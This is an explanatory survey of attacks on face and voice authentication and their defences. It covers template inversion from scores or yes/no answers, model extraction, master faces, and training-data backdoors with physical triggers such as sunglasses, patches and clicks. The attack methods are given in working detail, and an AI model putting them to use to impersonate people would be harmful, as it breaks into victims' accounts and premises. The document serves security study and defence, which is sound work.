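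PolyProtect, a scheme for face embeddings, gives each user a secret key made of coefficients and exponents. It takes the numbers in the embedding a few at a time and combines each group into one number. With groups of three, the first number of the protected template is

p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃

Here the *v*s are numbers from the embedding, and the key consists of the coefficients *c* and the exponents *e*. Suppose Ana's embedding has only six numbers (0.5, 0.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, −0.6), and her key has coefficients 3, −2 and 5 and exponents 2, 1 and 3. The first three numbers give 3 × 0.5² − 2 × 0.2 + 5 × (−0.4)³ = 0.03. The last three give −1.65 in the same way, so the system stores (0.03, −1.65).

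At her next login, Ana's embedding might be (0.52, 0.21, −0.38, 0.1, 0.28, −0.61). The same key turns it into about (0.12, −1.66), which is still close to the stored template. If the template leaks, the operator can give her a new key. For example, a key with coefficients −4, 1 and 2 and exponents 1, 3 and 2 turns her original embedding into about (−1.67, 0.35), which has no obvious relation to the old template.

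A thief who has both the template and the key has two equations in six unknowns, so many different embeddings fit. The groups can also overlap, which gives the matcher more to compare but leaves the thief with fewer possibilities. If each group starts one number after the previous one does, Ana's six numbers form four groups and the thief has four equations. In Han and colleagues' version, the protected template had 508 numbers, only four fewer than the original embedding.

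The thief needs only an embedding close enough to the victim's to pass. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) therefore measures how often a numerical solver finds a solution and how often that solution matches the victim. Success increased with overlap and was generally lower at stricter thresholds.

In *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) found that the templates are also easier to invert when the solver compares the protected templates' directions instead of the straight-line distance between them, which earlier tests had used. They then developed an algorithm that selects keys for their resistance to inversion. Templates protected with these keys were significantly harder to invert than those protected with random keys, and about equally hard to invert at different amounts of overlap.

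Reissuing a template after every leak can also help a thief. A thief who collects three of Ana's protected templates, each made from the same embedding with a different key, has six equations instead of two, as many as there are unknowns. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* tests this kind of combined attack. If Ana enrolled again with a new photograph, the equations would agree only approximately, but an operator should still not assume that reissuing is harmless.

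Han and colleagues attacked protected templates by training their translation network on protected embeddings, without solving equations. They tested the rebuilt faces on the same four recognisers, again at a FAR of 1%.

| Protection | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 90.7% | 66.5% | 76.9% |
| PolyProtect | 50.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| SlerpFace | 79.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
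| MLP-Hash | 82.1% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 71.6% |

SlerpFace, which rotates the embedding towards random noise, and PolyProtect both greatly reduced the attacker's success on three of the recognisers, but every success rate was still well above the 1% that a stranger would achieve. MLP-Hash did much worse. It passes the embedding through a network with random weights that should be different for each user, but Han and colleagues used the same weights for everyone. An attacker can therefore practise on other people's faces to learn how to undo the transformation. The result shows the risk of shared keys more than how well MLP-Hash works as designed.

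Homomorphic encryption lets the system compare embeddings while they remain encrypted, though Han and colleagues note that it requires a lot of computation. It hides the stored embeddings but not the system's decisions to accept or reject, and *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) describes how an attacker can rebuild a protected template from those decisions alone.

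## Access gained from what the model's answers reveal

An attacker can rebuild a template without access to storage, using only the accept or reject decisions that the authenticator gives to anyone who tries to log in. *Exploit the Leak* (2023) grades matchers by how much information each answer reveals. The minimum is one bit, accept or reject, which every login must reveal. A server that stays silent after a failed attempt still reveals this bit. Some matchers also reveal the distance between the sample and the template, and some reveal which positions in the template disagree with the sample.

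### Climbing the match score

Suppose the payroll program shows a similarity score after each attempt on Ana's account. Ben submits an arbitrary face and scores 0.20. He alters it slightly at random and gets 0.18, so he discards the change. Another alteration gives 0.23, so he keeps it and continues from there. With enough attempts, this method, called hill climbing, can get Ben into Ana's account without a photograph of her or any knowledge of the network.

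*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* measured how many attempts an attacker needs to approximate a face template from the matcher's answers. The system stored templates for 300 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild under homomorphic encryption. The attacker submitted embeddings directly to the matcher and saw the squared distance each time. After 4,000 attempts, the embeddings refined by hill climbing were still about 0.33 from the real templates on average. These were poor reconstructions but close enough to be accepted, because at a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.1% the system accepted anything within 1.18 for one recogniser and 0.967 for the other.

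Hill climbing uses only the fact that a score went up or down. The scores themselves contain much more. Take a template of just two numbers, (a, b), and three attempts whose squared distances come back as 10, 5 and 9:

- attempt (0, 0): a² + b² = 10
- attempt (1, 0): (a − 1)² + b² = 5
- attempt (0, 1): a² + (b − 1)² = 9

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 2a − 1 = 5, so a is 3. Subtracting the third from the first leaves 2b − 1 = 1, so b is 1. The same method recovers a template of 512 numbers in 513 attempts, exactly apart from rounding error.

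Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, reduced the number of attempts to about 50 by choosing queries along the directions in which real people's embeddings vary most. Fifty attempts give only 50 equations, which cannot determine an arbitrary embedding of 512 numbers, so the reduction depends on real faces occupying a small part of the embedding space.

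### When the only answer is yes or no

When a system hides its scores, an attacker cannot use hill climbing, because a rejection does not show how close the attempt was. The attacker can still find the boundary of the accepted region and use it to locate the centre.

The attack in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* starts by submitting other people's embeddings until the system accepts one. At a FAR of 0.1%, this takes 1,000 attempts on average. The attacker then moves from the accepted point in a random direction, far enough that the system must reject, and repeatedly tests the midpoint between the latest accepted and rejected points. Each test halves the gap, so after 20 tests the attacker has a point almost exactly on the boundary of the accepted region. Every point on this boundary is the same distance from the template, so 513 of them give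 the same kind of equations as before. The subtraction cancels the threshold, so the attacker doesn't need to know it.

For a template of *d* numbers and *P* halvings per edge point, the expected number of attempts is

1/FAR + P(d + 1)

With *P* at 20 and *d* at 512, that comes to 11,260 attempts at a FAR of 0.1%. Rahimi and colleagues later combined the search with a diffusion model that generates faces. The model rules out embeddings that no real face would produce, so the attacker needs fewer edge points.

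| What the attacker sees | Method | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Hill climbing | 4,000 | Inexact, but inside the threshold |
| Score | Solving equations | 513 | Practically exact |
| Score | Equations with well-chosen queries | About 50 | Practically exact |
| Yes or no | Edge search | 10,360 to 11,260 | Practically exact |
| Yes or no | Edge search with a face generator | About 2,000 | Practically exact |

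The attacker who sees only yes-or-no answers gets into the account during the first stage, as soon as the system accepts somebody else's embedding. The thousands of attempts that follow recover the victim's template, which is useful to an attacker who wants the victim's other accounts. At a FAR of 0.1%, the system that had leaked the answers accepted 99% to 100% of the faces rebuilt this way. A different recogniser, comparing them with a different photograph of the victim, accepted 34% to 55%.

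The figures also come from lenient thresholds. At the one-in-a-million false match rate that Apple gives for Face ID, the first stage alone would take about a million attempts. The attacker must also be able to run the same recogniser and submit embeddings directly to the matcher. A signed link between camera and matcher should prevent that direct submission. The attack is more plausible against a remote service that accepts whatever the user's device sends.

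### Model inversion

Model inversion uses a model's outputs to reconstruct an input that would produce them. The classic target is a network trained to distinguish a fixed list of people, with one output for each person. An attacker adjusts a picture until the output for one of them, Ana, is high, which produces an image the network classifies as Ana. A network like FaceNet has no output for her because she enrolled after training, so the attacker has to use comparisons with her template instead. If the matcher accepts only images, hill climbing becomes a search for a face image. In template inversion, by contrast, the attacker already has the stolen embedding.

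Searching through images used to take many queries. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) narrows the search to blends of eigenfaces, the main patterns by which face photographs differ. It uses only similarity scores, but Kim and colleagues estimate that it takes 20,000 queries, compared with between 4,000 and 50,000 for other score-based attacks.

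Kim and colleagues' attack relies on the observation that well-trained recognisers arrange faces in roughly the same pattern, so a public recogniser can stand in for a secret one. The attacker prepares 100 artificial faces whose embeddings are nearly perpendicular to one another, then has the target system score each face against the victim. Each score is roughly one coordinate of the victim's embedding. The attacker also scores the 100 faces against one another to find where the secret recogniser's arrangement differs from the public one, then corrects the estimate. An inversion network turns the corrected embedding into a picture.

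Kim and colleagues tested this attack on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. Amazon recommends a threshold of at least 99 for law enforcement. At that setting, the service accepted 92.8% of the pictures as matches for the victims, who came from the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset, compared with 0.33% for the earlier method they built on. Many of the pictures do not look much like the victims to a human.

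This result is serious for anyone who relied on a strict threshold, because the attacker can produce a usable face for a victim whose photograph they have never seen. The attack requires scores against the victim's enrolled face, which an ordinary user of a login screen doesn't get. Kim and colleagues submitted every picture as a file, so they did not test whether a liveness check would catch a printed or displayed copy.

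### Membership inference and model extraction

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. Models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones, so an attacker who notices that a recogniser places two photographs of Ana unusually close together might guess that she was in the training set.

A correct guess breaches Ana's privacy, but it doesn't get Ben into her account, because he still has no sample that the system would accept. Ana may not have an account at all, since the people in a face recogniser's training set are usually not its users. At most, knowing who is in the training set could help an attacker choose a target. For example, if a bank had trained its voice system on its customers' calls, learning that Ana was in the training set would suggest that she banks there, but the attacker would still need her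 voice.

Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a partial version of it. Someone with a table of the distances between cities can draw a map of them without knowing which way is north. Similarity scores between photographs likewise fix the positions of their embeddings relative to one another. If the columns of *A* are the secret embeddings, the table of scores is S = AᵀA. The attacker can factor *S* into LᵀL, where L = RA for some unknown rotation *R* (possibly with a reflection). Rotations and reflections preserve distances, so *L* is as useful as *A* for seeing where faces cluster. The attacker can then place a new photograph in the same coordinates by scoring it against the photographs already in the table.

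Building the map from 200 reference photographs and a public collection of about 93,000 faces cost around $100 on Amazon's service. This breaks no rule, because anyone can buy access and compare their own photographs. The map does not open an account by itself, because it contains none of the templates enrolled at a company that uses the service. But it lets the attacker practise on the same recogniser the company uses without using up login attempts. Customers often disclose which vendor they use, or an attacker can infer it from the vendor's published examples.

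### Samples that match many users

Paik and colleagues used their map to look for faces that each match many people. Fingerprint researchers had the idea earlier. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) describe MasterPrints as real or synthetic fingerprints that happen to match a large number of other people's. To make better ones, they trained a generator on real fingerprint images, then ran an evolutionary search over its inputs. In each round, the search kept the variants that a fingerprint matcher confused with the most people. The resulting fingerprints matched far more people than earlier MasterPrints had.

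Suppose one such print matches 4% of the users of a system whose FAR is 0.1%. A random stranger's finger would match 0.1% of users, so the print matches 40 times as many. Five prints that match entirely different users would cover 20%, while five strangers' fingers would cover at most 0.5%. If the prints overlapped only by chance, they would cover 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5%. But five near-copies of the best print would match mostly the same people and might cover little more than 4%. *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) therefore evolves several prints as a set. These sets covered significantly more users than prints evolved one at a time.

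Master faces extend the idea to face recognition. According to *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020), an attacker could produce them in less than a day on an ordinary PC, using a face generator and a recogniser from the internet. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues suggest in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) that master faces come from dense areas of the embedding space, where many people's templates lie close together. When they simulated showing the faces to a camera, the faces generally still matched.

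*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) found a demographic pattern that fits this explanation. Its nine master faces tended to look old, and the faces of white men over 60 varied less than those of younger groups, so one master face could cover more of them. In *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), a single image sometimes covered more than 20% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild.

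The main objection came the same year, in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022). Earlier studies had used older recognisers and fairly small test sets, and had seldom tested a master face on any recogniser but the one used to make it. In the paper's tests, master faces made on one recogniser did about as well on another as random strangers' faces. Both findings can be true, because a search that rewards matches on one network will find that network's dense areas, and another network's may be elsewhere. A real attacker rarely has the target's network, so the 20% figure is a poor measure of the risk to a deployed system.

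Paik and colleagues accept that older master faces fail against modern recognisers, but argue that master faces can succeed if the attacker buys access. They compared five master faces with five random faces at a FAR of 0.01%, on the open recogniser ElasticFace and on Amazon's service. The table gives the share of people matched by at least one of the five faces in each set.

| Recogniser and test collection | Five random faces | Master faces made on a different public recogniser | Master faces made from the target's own scores |
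|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace, Labeled Faces in the Wild | 0.054% | 0.090% | 0.441% |
| ElasticFace, CASIA-WebFace | 0.055% | 0.171% | 0.445% |
| Amazon, Labeled Faces in the Wild | 0.049% | 0.039% | 0.143% |
| Amazon, CASIA-WebFace | 0.055% | 0.189% | 0.158% |

Faces tailored to the target beat random ones in every row, by a factor of about three on Amazon and eight on ElasticFace. Across all tests with 5 to 30 attempts and a FAR of 0.01% or lower, the factor ranged from 1.75 to 9.5. In the last row, faces made without access to Amazon's scores did slightly better than the tailored ones, so any one cell may be misleading. Paik and colleagues report the settings that worked best, which a real attacker would have to guess, but they skipped a refinement step on Amazon to save money.

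The absolute rates are far below 20%. With five tailored faces on Amazon's recogniser, an attacker has about one chance in 700 of getting into Ana's account. An attacker who would accept any account has a better chance. Across 10,000 accounts, the same five faces would open about 14, compared with about five for random faces. In a one-to-many search, a match with any enrolled person is enough, so with 1,000 people enrolled the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − 0.00143)^1000, or about 76%, compared with about 39% for random faces.

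The master faces made for Amazon's service look like white men, but they also matched women and people who are not white. A guard watching the camera might notice the mismatch, but no one would see it during an unattended login.

### Hiding scores, limiting queries and adding noise

The easiest defence is to hide the score. On the figures above, this raises the number of attempts needed to recover a template from about 50 to about 2,000. However, legitimate customers of a recognition service may need the score to set their own threshold. Kim and colleagues point out that the company's developers and other insiders may still see the raw scores. Hiding the score at login does nothing against master faces, because the attacker gets scores from a separate, paid account and only needs the target to accept the face.

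Rounding the similarity score makes hill climbing harder but doesn't prevent it. If a matcher reports scores only to the nearest tenth, most small changes to the input leave the reported score unchanged, and simple hill climbing stalls. *Security in biometric systems* (2020) traces this defence to the 2001 specification of BioAPI, a programming standard for biometrics, and reports that Andy Adler overcame it with a modified form of hill climbing. This is to be expected, because attackers can recover a template even from yes-or-no answers, which are scores rounded to two values. They search for the point where the answer changes, and finer rounding gives them more such points.

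A limit on attempts helps more, because all of these attacks depend on repetition. Locking the account after five failures in a row would stop an edge search of 2,000 queries, but Paik and colleagues note that limits often reset after a period or a successful login. If Ana logs in once a day, Ben can make four failed attempts between her logins without triggering the lock. At that rate, 2,000 queries would take 500 days, but the 50 queries that suffice when the system reveals scores would take 13 days. An attacker with five master faces could try them all within most limits, without waiting for a reset. A strict limit also lets anyone lock Ana out by failing on purpose.

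A service could instead look for suspicious sequences of queries. Hill climbing and edge searches produce a series of near-identical samples, each based on the model's previous answer. Kim and colleagues' 100 faces are fixed in advance and very different from one another, so a detector that looks for gradual change would find little. Rahimi and colleagues recommend both limiting queries and detecting edge searches, but they tested neither.

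Adding random noise to the answers makes each one less informative. If the noise is fresh every time, however, an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers, and 100 repeats reduce the error tenfold. Noise is therefore of little use without a query limit. The noise also causes wrong decisions near the threshold, so the system rejects the rightful user more often or accepts more strangers.

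Differential privacy makes the idea precise. A randomised system *M* satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data, and any set of outputs *O*,

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ O]

When ε is small, the output is almost equally likely with or without Ana's data. Training a model with this guarantee directly limits membership inference, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. It does not protect Ana's template, because the template is not training data.

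Differential privacy conflicts with the purpose of the login decision, which has to depend heavily on whether the stored template is Ana's. At the rates Microsoft gives for its Windows 10 algorithm, the system accepts her face at least 95% of the time if the template is hers, and less than once in 100,000 times if it is a random stranger's. The first probability is at least 95,000 times the second, so ε must be at least about 11.5 for a single answer. A guarantee that loose offers little protection, and each further answer weakens it.

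Noise may be more useful on the scores that a recognition service sells. Paik and colleagues propose adding it there to spoil the attacker's map, and suggest a form of differential privacy designed for directions on a sphere, but they have not tested this. Their results were weaker on Amazon's service, which they attribute to errors in converting Amazon's confidence scores into similarities. This is mild evidence that noise would help.

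Vendors can also change the recogniser. Kim and colleagues tried their 100-query attack on two networks trained with different methods, at a FAR of one in a million. One spreads faces more evenly through the embedding space, and the attack's success fell to 41%, from 85% and 89% on comparable networks. The other's arrangement of faces is less similar to that of the public recognisers, and success fell to 0.13%. The attacker used the same public stand-in throughout, so a better-matched one might restore some of the attack's success. Switching networks also makes every stored template obsolete, so the operator would have to enrol all its users again or recompute their templates from saved photographs, which are also a target for theft.

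## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The attacks on templates and scores left the recogniser unchanged, but someone who can add samples to its training data can change the recogniser itself. Suppose Ben's employer trains its own face classifier for the payroll program, with one label per employee. Ben takes 50 pictures of strangers, edits the same purple sunglasses onto each face, labels them all "Carla" and slips them into the training set.

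Training adjusts the network until its answers match as many labels as possible. Ben's 50 faces look nothing like Carla or one another, so the easiest way to match their labels is to learn to identify anyone in purple sunglasses as Carla. The network learns this while also learning to tell staff apart. When Ben later puts on purple sunglasses, the classifier identifies him as Carla, and the program gives him an administrator's rights. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the sunglasses are its trigger.

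Ben's labels are wrong, so a colleague who compared them with the pictures might catch him. A clean-label attack keeps the labels correct by adding the trigger only to real pictures of the target. *WICKED ODDITIES*, a 2025 conference paper, studies an attacker who supplies only the target person's pictures and knows nothing about the model or the other people in the training set.

Researchers judge a backdoor by two rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered samples that the model assigns to the attacker's target. Clean accuracy is the share of samples without the trigger that it classifies correctly. The attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy, because a drop in accuracy might prompt the vendor to look for a cause.

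### A few dozen samples

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed that data poisoning could plant a backdoor even if the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of its training data. The attacker's aim, they wrote, is to "get higher privilege than he is supposed to have". Their dataset held about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. They trained a face classifier called DeepID from scratch on the poisoned data, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier's confidence was above 85%.

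The attack that needed the fewest poisoned images used one photograph as the key. Chen and colleagues added five slightly noisy copies of it to the training set under somebody else's name. In all ten runs, the classifier gave that name to the photograph and to every new noisy copy. This backdoor works only for that photograph and its near-copies, but one that uses sunglasses as the key works for anyone who wears them. Editing purple sunglasses onto 57 training images gave an attack success rate of around 90%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for the unpoisoned model.

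The attacker can also make the sunglasses almost transparent in the training images, because a reviewer might notice them there, and wear an ordinary pair when authenticating. Again, 57 images were enough for a success rate above 90%. But the same number of images gave a success rate of only 7.25% when the trigger was a faint pair of large black-framed glasses, which cover less of the face.

Chen and colleagues then photographed five friends in real glasses from five angles each. They tested each friend on a model whose poisoned data included photographs of the other four. With 40 poisoned samples, two of the five passed as the target every time they wore the sunglasses. The other three still failed sometimes with 200.

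Ben's 50 samples would be 0.01% of a training set of 500,000. A reviewer who looked at 1,000 images chosen at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing any of them. Testing the finished model on 10,000 clean images would not reveal the planted rule, because it has no effect on a picture without the trigger. If one person in the test set wore the same sunglasses, the resulting error would lower accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

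Poisoned images make up a larger share of the images labeled with the target's name than of the whole training set. Chen and colleagues had about 470 images per person on average, so 57 poisoned images would be roughly a ninth of those with the target's label. This may help explain why so few were enough.

Similar attacks work on networks that identify speakers by voice. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used 0.22-second clicks from objects such as pens and keyboards as triggers. They added a click to 0.85% of the recordings used to train a network to distinguish 5,994 speakers. The network then identified recordings with the click as the target speaker 97.49% of the time, while its accuracy on clean recordings fell from 92.17% to 92.14%. With 50 targets, each with its own click, the attack succeeded 60% to 69% of the time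 on average, depending on the click's volume.

They also tried one click for 20 targets. The network output the intended target only 5% of the time, but nearly all its other outputs were among the remaining 19. This would be useless for getting into one particular account, but enough for getting into a building that all 20 people may enter.

The clicks were about as loud as the speech. Fortier and colleagues added them digitally, so clicks played in a room might work less well. Other triggers are harder to hear. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* lists an attack that uses an emotional tone of voice and has success rates up to 98.9%. It also lists one that uses voice conversion and has a 99.94% success rate after poisoning 1% of the data. The trigger in *GDBack* (2026) is an all-pass filter, which delays some frequencies more than others without changing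 their volume.

### No label for the victim

All these attacks target closed-set systems, in which the training data includes everyone the system must recognise, such as a classifier that a company trains on its own staff. Most face and voice authenticators are open-set. Like FaceNet, they have no label for someone who enrols after training, so Ben cannot attach his trigger to Carla's name. He could attach it to someone in the training set, but that person probably has no account.

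Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that backdoors designed for closed-set classifiers performed poorly in open-set recognition. Adding a term to the training objective gave better results, but this requires an attacker to control the training as well as some of the data.

An attacker can work around the missing label by finding a training speaker who sounds like the victim. If the trigger moves Ben's voice to that speaker's part of the embedding space, his voice may also be close enough to match the victim's template. Fortier and colleagues first reused a model they had poisoned for 20 arbitrary training speakers, and paired each speaker with the most similar enrolled person. Success rates were mostly below 20%. They then chose the 20 most similar pairs from 1,211 enrolled people and 5,994 training speakers. Success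 rates exceeded 90% for several victims, though some attacks failed even on very similar pairs.

The second test shows what an unusually lucky attacker could do. Most enrolled people had no training speaker that similar, and the attacker would have to know before training who was going to enrol. The system also ran at its equal error rate (EER), a lenient setting. An earlier method needed no such knowledge because it planted a separate trigger for each cluster of similar voices. The attacker then tried the triggers in turn, which could take 25 attempts, more than most systems would allow. Fortier and colleagues report that this earlier method did not work on their larger dataset.

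In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021), Guo, Tondi and Barni built a backdoor that could open any account, including those of people who enrolled later. They targeted a Siamese network, which takes two face images and outputs the probability that they show the same person. In a small share of the training pairs, they replaced one face with the attacker's and labeled the pair as a match. The network learned to accept a pair if both faces belonged to the same person or if either face was the attacker's.

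The test used new photographs of the attacker against 5,749 people who were not in the training set. With 1% of the pairs poisoned, a single attempt succeeded 56% to 79% of the time. With 3% poisoned, it succeeded 85% to 98% of the time, and three attempts with different photographs raised this to about 99%. An unpoisoned network accepted the same faces less than 2% of the time. The attacker had full control of training, as a company that trains models for others would.

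This method suits a network whose final layers decide whether two faces match. Guo and colleagues trained only those layers and left the part that computes the embeddings unchanged. A system that measures the distance between embeddings has no such layers, so the trigger has to move the attacker's embedding to a point close to everyone's template at once.

Geometry limits how many users one sample can match. If all templates have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, the squares of a sample's similarities to them add up to at most 1. When a match requires a similarity of 0.3, one sample can therefore match at most 11 users, because 12 × 0.3² is 1.08. Real templates are not exactly perpendicular, so this limit is approximate.

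In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tried to train such a universal trigger into five face recognisers that compare embeddings directly. The trigger never matched more than 15.2% of the time, and the highest rates came from the networks that were worst at ordinary recognition.

### An accomplice who enrols with the trigger

Le Roux and colleagues had much more success when an insider enrolled while wearing the trigger. They added a small patch to 5% of the training images and labelled them all as one person. The recogniser learned to reserve a region of the embedding space for faces with the patch, regardless of whose they were. If *k* is the patch, then

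f(Ana + k) ≈ f(Ben + k)

while f(Ana) and f(Ben) stay far apart. If Ana enrols with the patch on, her template lands in the reserved region, and so does Ben's sample when he wears the same patch. Up to 100% of such pairs matched, with no loss of performance on ordinary faces. The attacker only had to poison the data, without changing the training objective as Voth and colleagues had.

The success rates for the open-set attacks are not directly comparable, because the systems and thresholds differ.

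| Way round the missing label | What the attacker needs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A training speaker who sounds like the victim (Fortier and colleagues) | Poisoned data, and advance knowledge of the victim | Mostly below 20%, but above 90% for some very similar pairs |
| A network that accepts the attacker as anyone (Guo and colleagues) | Control of training | 85% to 98% per attempt with 3% poisoned |
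| A trigger that matches ordinary users (Le Roux and colleagues) | Poisoned data or control of training | At most 15.2% |
| An insider who enrols with the trigger (Le Roux and colleagues) | Poisoned data and an accomplice | Up to 100% |

The last row has the highest figure but gives the attacker the least. The trigger does not open Carla's account. It gives Ben only the rights that Ana has and is willing to share, and she could have shared them by telling him her password. The backdoor is more useful where the face check is meant to prevent that kind of sharing, such as at the door of a secure building. Anyone with the patch could go in, and the log would show Ana each time.

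Le Roux and colleagues also reduced the number of poisoned images to find out when the attack stopped working. On the one network they tried, it still succeeded more than 99% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned, but only 0.4% to 4.2% of the time with 0.01% poisoned. In a set of 500,000 images, those rates correspond to 250 and 50 poisoned images. They suggest that the network forgets the trigger if it appears too rarely in training. Each training batch held 1,024 images, so at 0.01% only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned image. The limit could be lower with a different batch size or trigger, so a vendor should not treat 0.01% as safe.

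### Getting past the other checks

In a complete face system, a trigger has to get past the face detector and the liveness check before it reaches the embedding model. Le Roux and colleagues calculated an overall rate for each attack by multiplying the shares that passed each stage. For the small patch on one set of models, this gave

99.0% × 20.5% × 97.8% = 19.8%

The embedding model matched nearly every pair that reached it, but the liveness check, which had no backdoor, rejected about four in five patched faces. A faint wave pattern across the whole face worked better, succeeding 71.3% of the time overall.

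The attacker can put the backdoor in the liveness check instead, as *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* also proposes. This avoids the missing label, because the only labels are "live" and "spoof", which also apply to users who enrol later. Tested alone, the two liveness models that Le Roux and colleagues poisoned accepted at least 99.9% of fake faces with the trigger. Ben could then hold up a printed photograph of Carla with the trigger on it, without an accomplice, but the trigger might stop the photograph from matching her template. Le Roux and colleagues assumed in their tests of the whole system that both people wore the trigger, so those tests do not measure this attack.

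They also tried physical triggers, including a beige sticky note that the person held up next to their face. Ten people took part over two days. Pairs of pictures from the same day got through the whole system about 70% of the time, compared with about 20% for pairs from different days, probably because the lighting had changed. The lower figure is more realistic because people seldom enrol and log in under identical conditions.

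A backdoor in the face detector was more reliable. It made the detector treat a pattern printed on white paper as a face, and anyone with a printer could copy the pattern. If the insider enrolled the pattern and the attacker later showed a copy, the system matched the two more than 95% of the time.

An attacker with an accomplice may not need a backdoor. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a specially designed mask that makes different wearers look alike to an unpoisoned recogniser. In Le Roux and colleagues' tests, the mask got through the whole system about as often as their patch backdoors did.

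### Who could plant a backdoor

The simplest case is someone like Ben, who has access to the training data. Chen and colleagues argue that one dishonest or compromised member of a data collection team would be enough, because the attack needs so few poisoned samples.

An outside supplier could do the same, perhaps without knowing it. In a Microsoft list of threats to machine learning, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) give the example of a company that collects training data from a website it trusts. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the data, and the company trains on the altered data.

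The publisher of a pre-trained model has the most power because it controls the training objective as well as the data. It could therefore use the methods of Guo and colleagues or Voth and colleagues. Many developers download and adapt pre-trained models because training a large network is expensive. Marshall and colleagues also warn that someone could tamper with models in a public collection and affect everyone who downloads them.

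*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* calls backdoor attacks that manipulate the training data "far from feasible", because attackers often know little about the system. Chen and colleagues' results partly answer this objection, since their attacker did not know the model. But the attacker still has to get samples into the right dataset before training and then wait for the product to ship. That would be very hard for an outsider if the vendor collects its own data under tight control. A small company that combines downloaded models with pictures from the web is much more exposed. The researchers in all these studies poisoned their own models, so the results show what a backdoor can do but not how often anyone plants one.

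### Finding or removing a backdoor

The vendor could filter the training data before using it. Chen and colleagues tried two simple filters on their own attacks. The first looked for people with suspiciously many images, but the number per person already varied so much that the poisoned images did not stand out. The second removed the 5% of images that differed most from the average image, but none of the poisoned images were among them.

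Le Roux and colleagues propose filtering during training instead. They noticed that the network learned the poisoned identity faster than the genuine ones, presumably because a patch is simpler than a face. After every 500 batches, their method, early identity pruning, removes the identity that the network currently recognises best, until ten are gone. The backdoor disappeared from all five networks by batch 3,000, and removing nine genuine identities did not noticeably harm recognition.

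They also recommend limiting the number of images per person. In the set of 500,000 images, a limit of 50 would keep a single poisoned identity to at most 0.01% of the data, the level at which their attack failed.

Both defences assume that the poisoned images are all labelled as one person. Le Roux and colleagues gave the triggered images random labels when they tried to create a universal trigger. Someone wearing the trigger did not match ordinary users, but two people who both wore it matched each other at least 95% of the time on all five networks. An attacker who spread the poisoned images across many people in this way would stay under the limit for each person, and removing ten people would leave most of the poisoned images in place. The defences may therefore work less well against an attacker who knows about them.

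A defender can also search the finished model for a trigger. With a closed-set classifier, for each label, the defender can look for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be the trigger. An open-set recogniser has no fixed list of labels, so the defender would have to look for a pattern that makes different people match.

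Because the number of possible trigger patterns is enormous, *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) limits the search to things a person could wear. Its test backdoor needed 500 poisoned images and succeeded 99.19% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 98.34%. Attackers have meanwhile moved to triggers that are not separate objects. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a subtle makeup trigger and proposes using models trained on both pictures and text to spot the poisoned images. The emotional tone and the all-pass filter are similarly hard to detect in voice recordings because they change the whole recording instead of adding a distinct sound, such as a click.

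A company that has downloaded a suspect model can try to remove any backdoor without finding it first. Fine-tuning continues the training on clean data, which may stop the network from responding to the trigger. Fine-pruning first deletes neurons that clean data hardly uses, because the backdoor may depend on them, and then fine-tunes the network. In a test on 500 people in *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024), fine-pruning reduced a simple backdoor's success rate from 83% to 11%, and fine-tuning alone to 3%. According to the paper, the backdoor was easy to remove partly because the dataset had only 14 images per person.

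The same paper presents a counter-attack called Venom. It trains the backdoor to use the neurons that the network needs to recognise the target's real pictures, so a defender can't delete those neurons without harming ordinary recognition. Backdoors strengthened this way survived both treatments better. Pruning also only partly weakened the emotional-voice backdoor, according to the survey of voice attacks.

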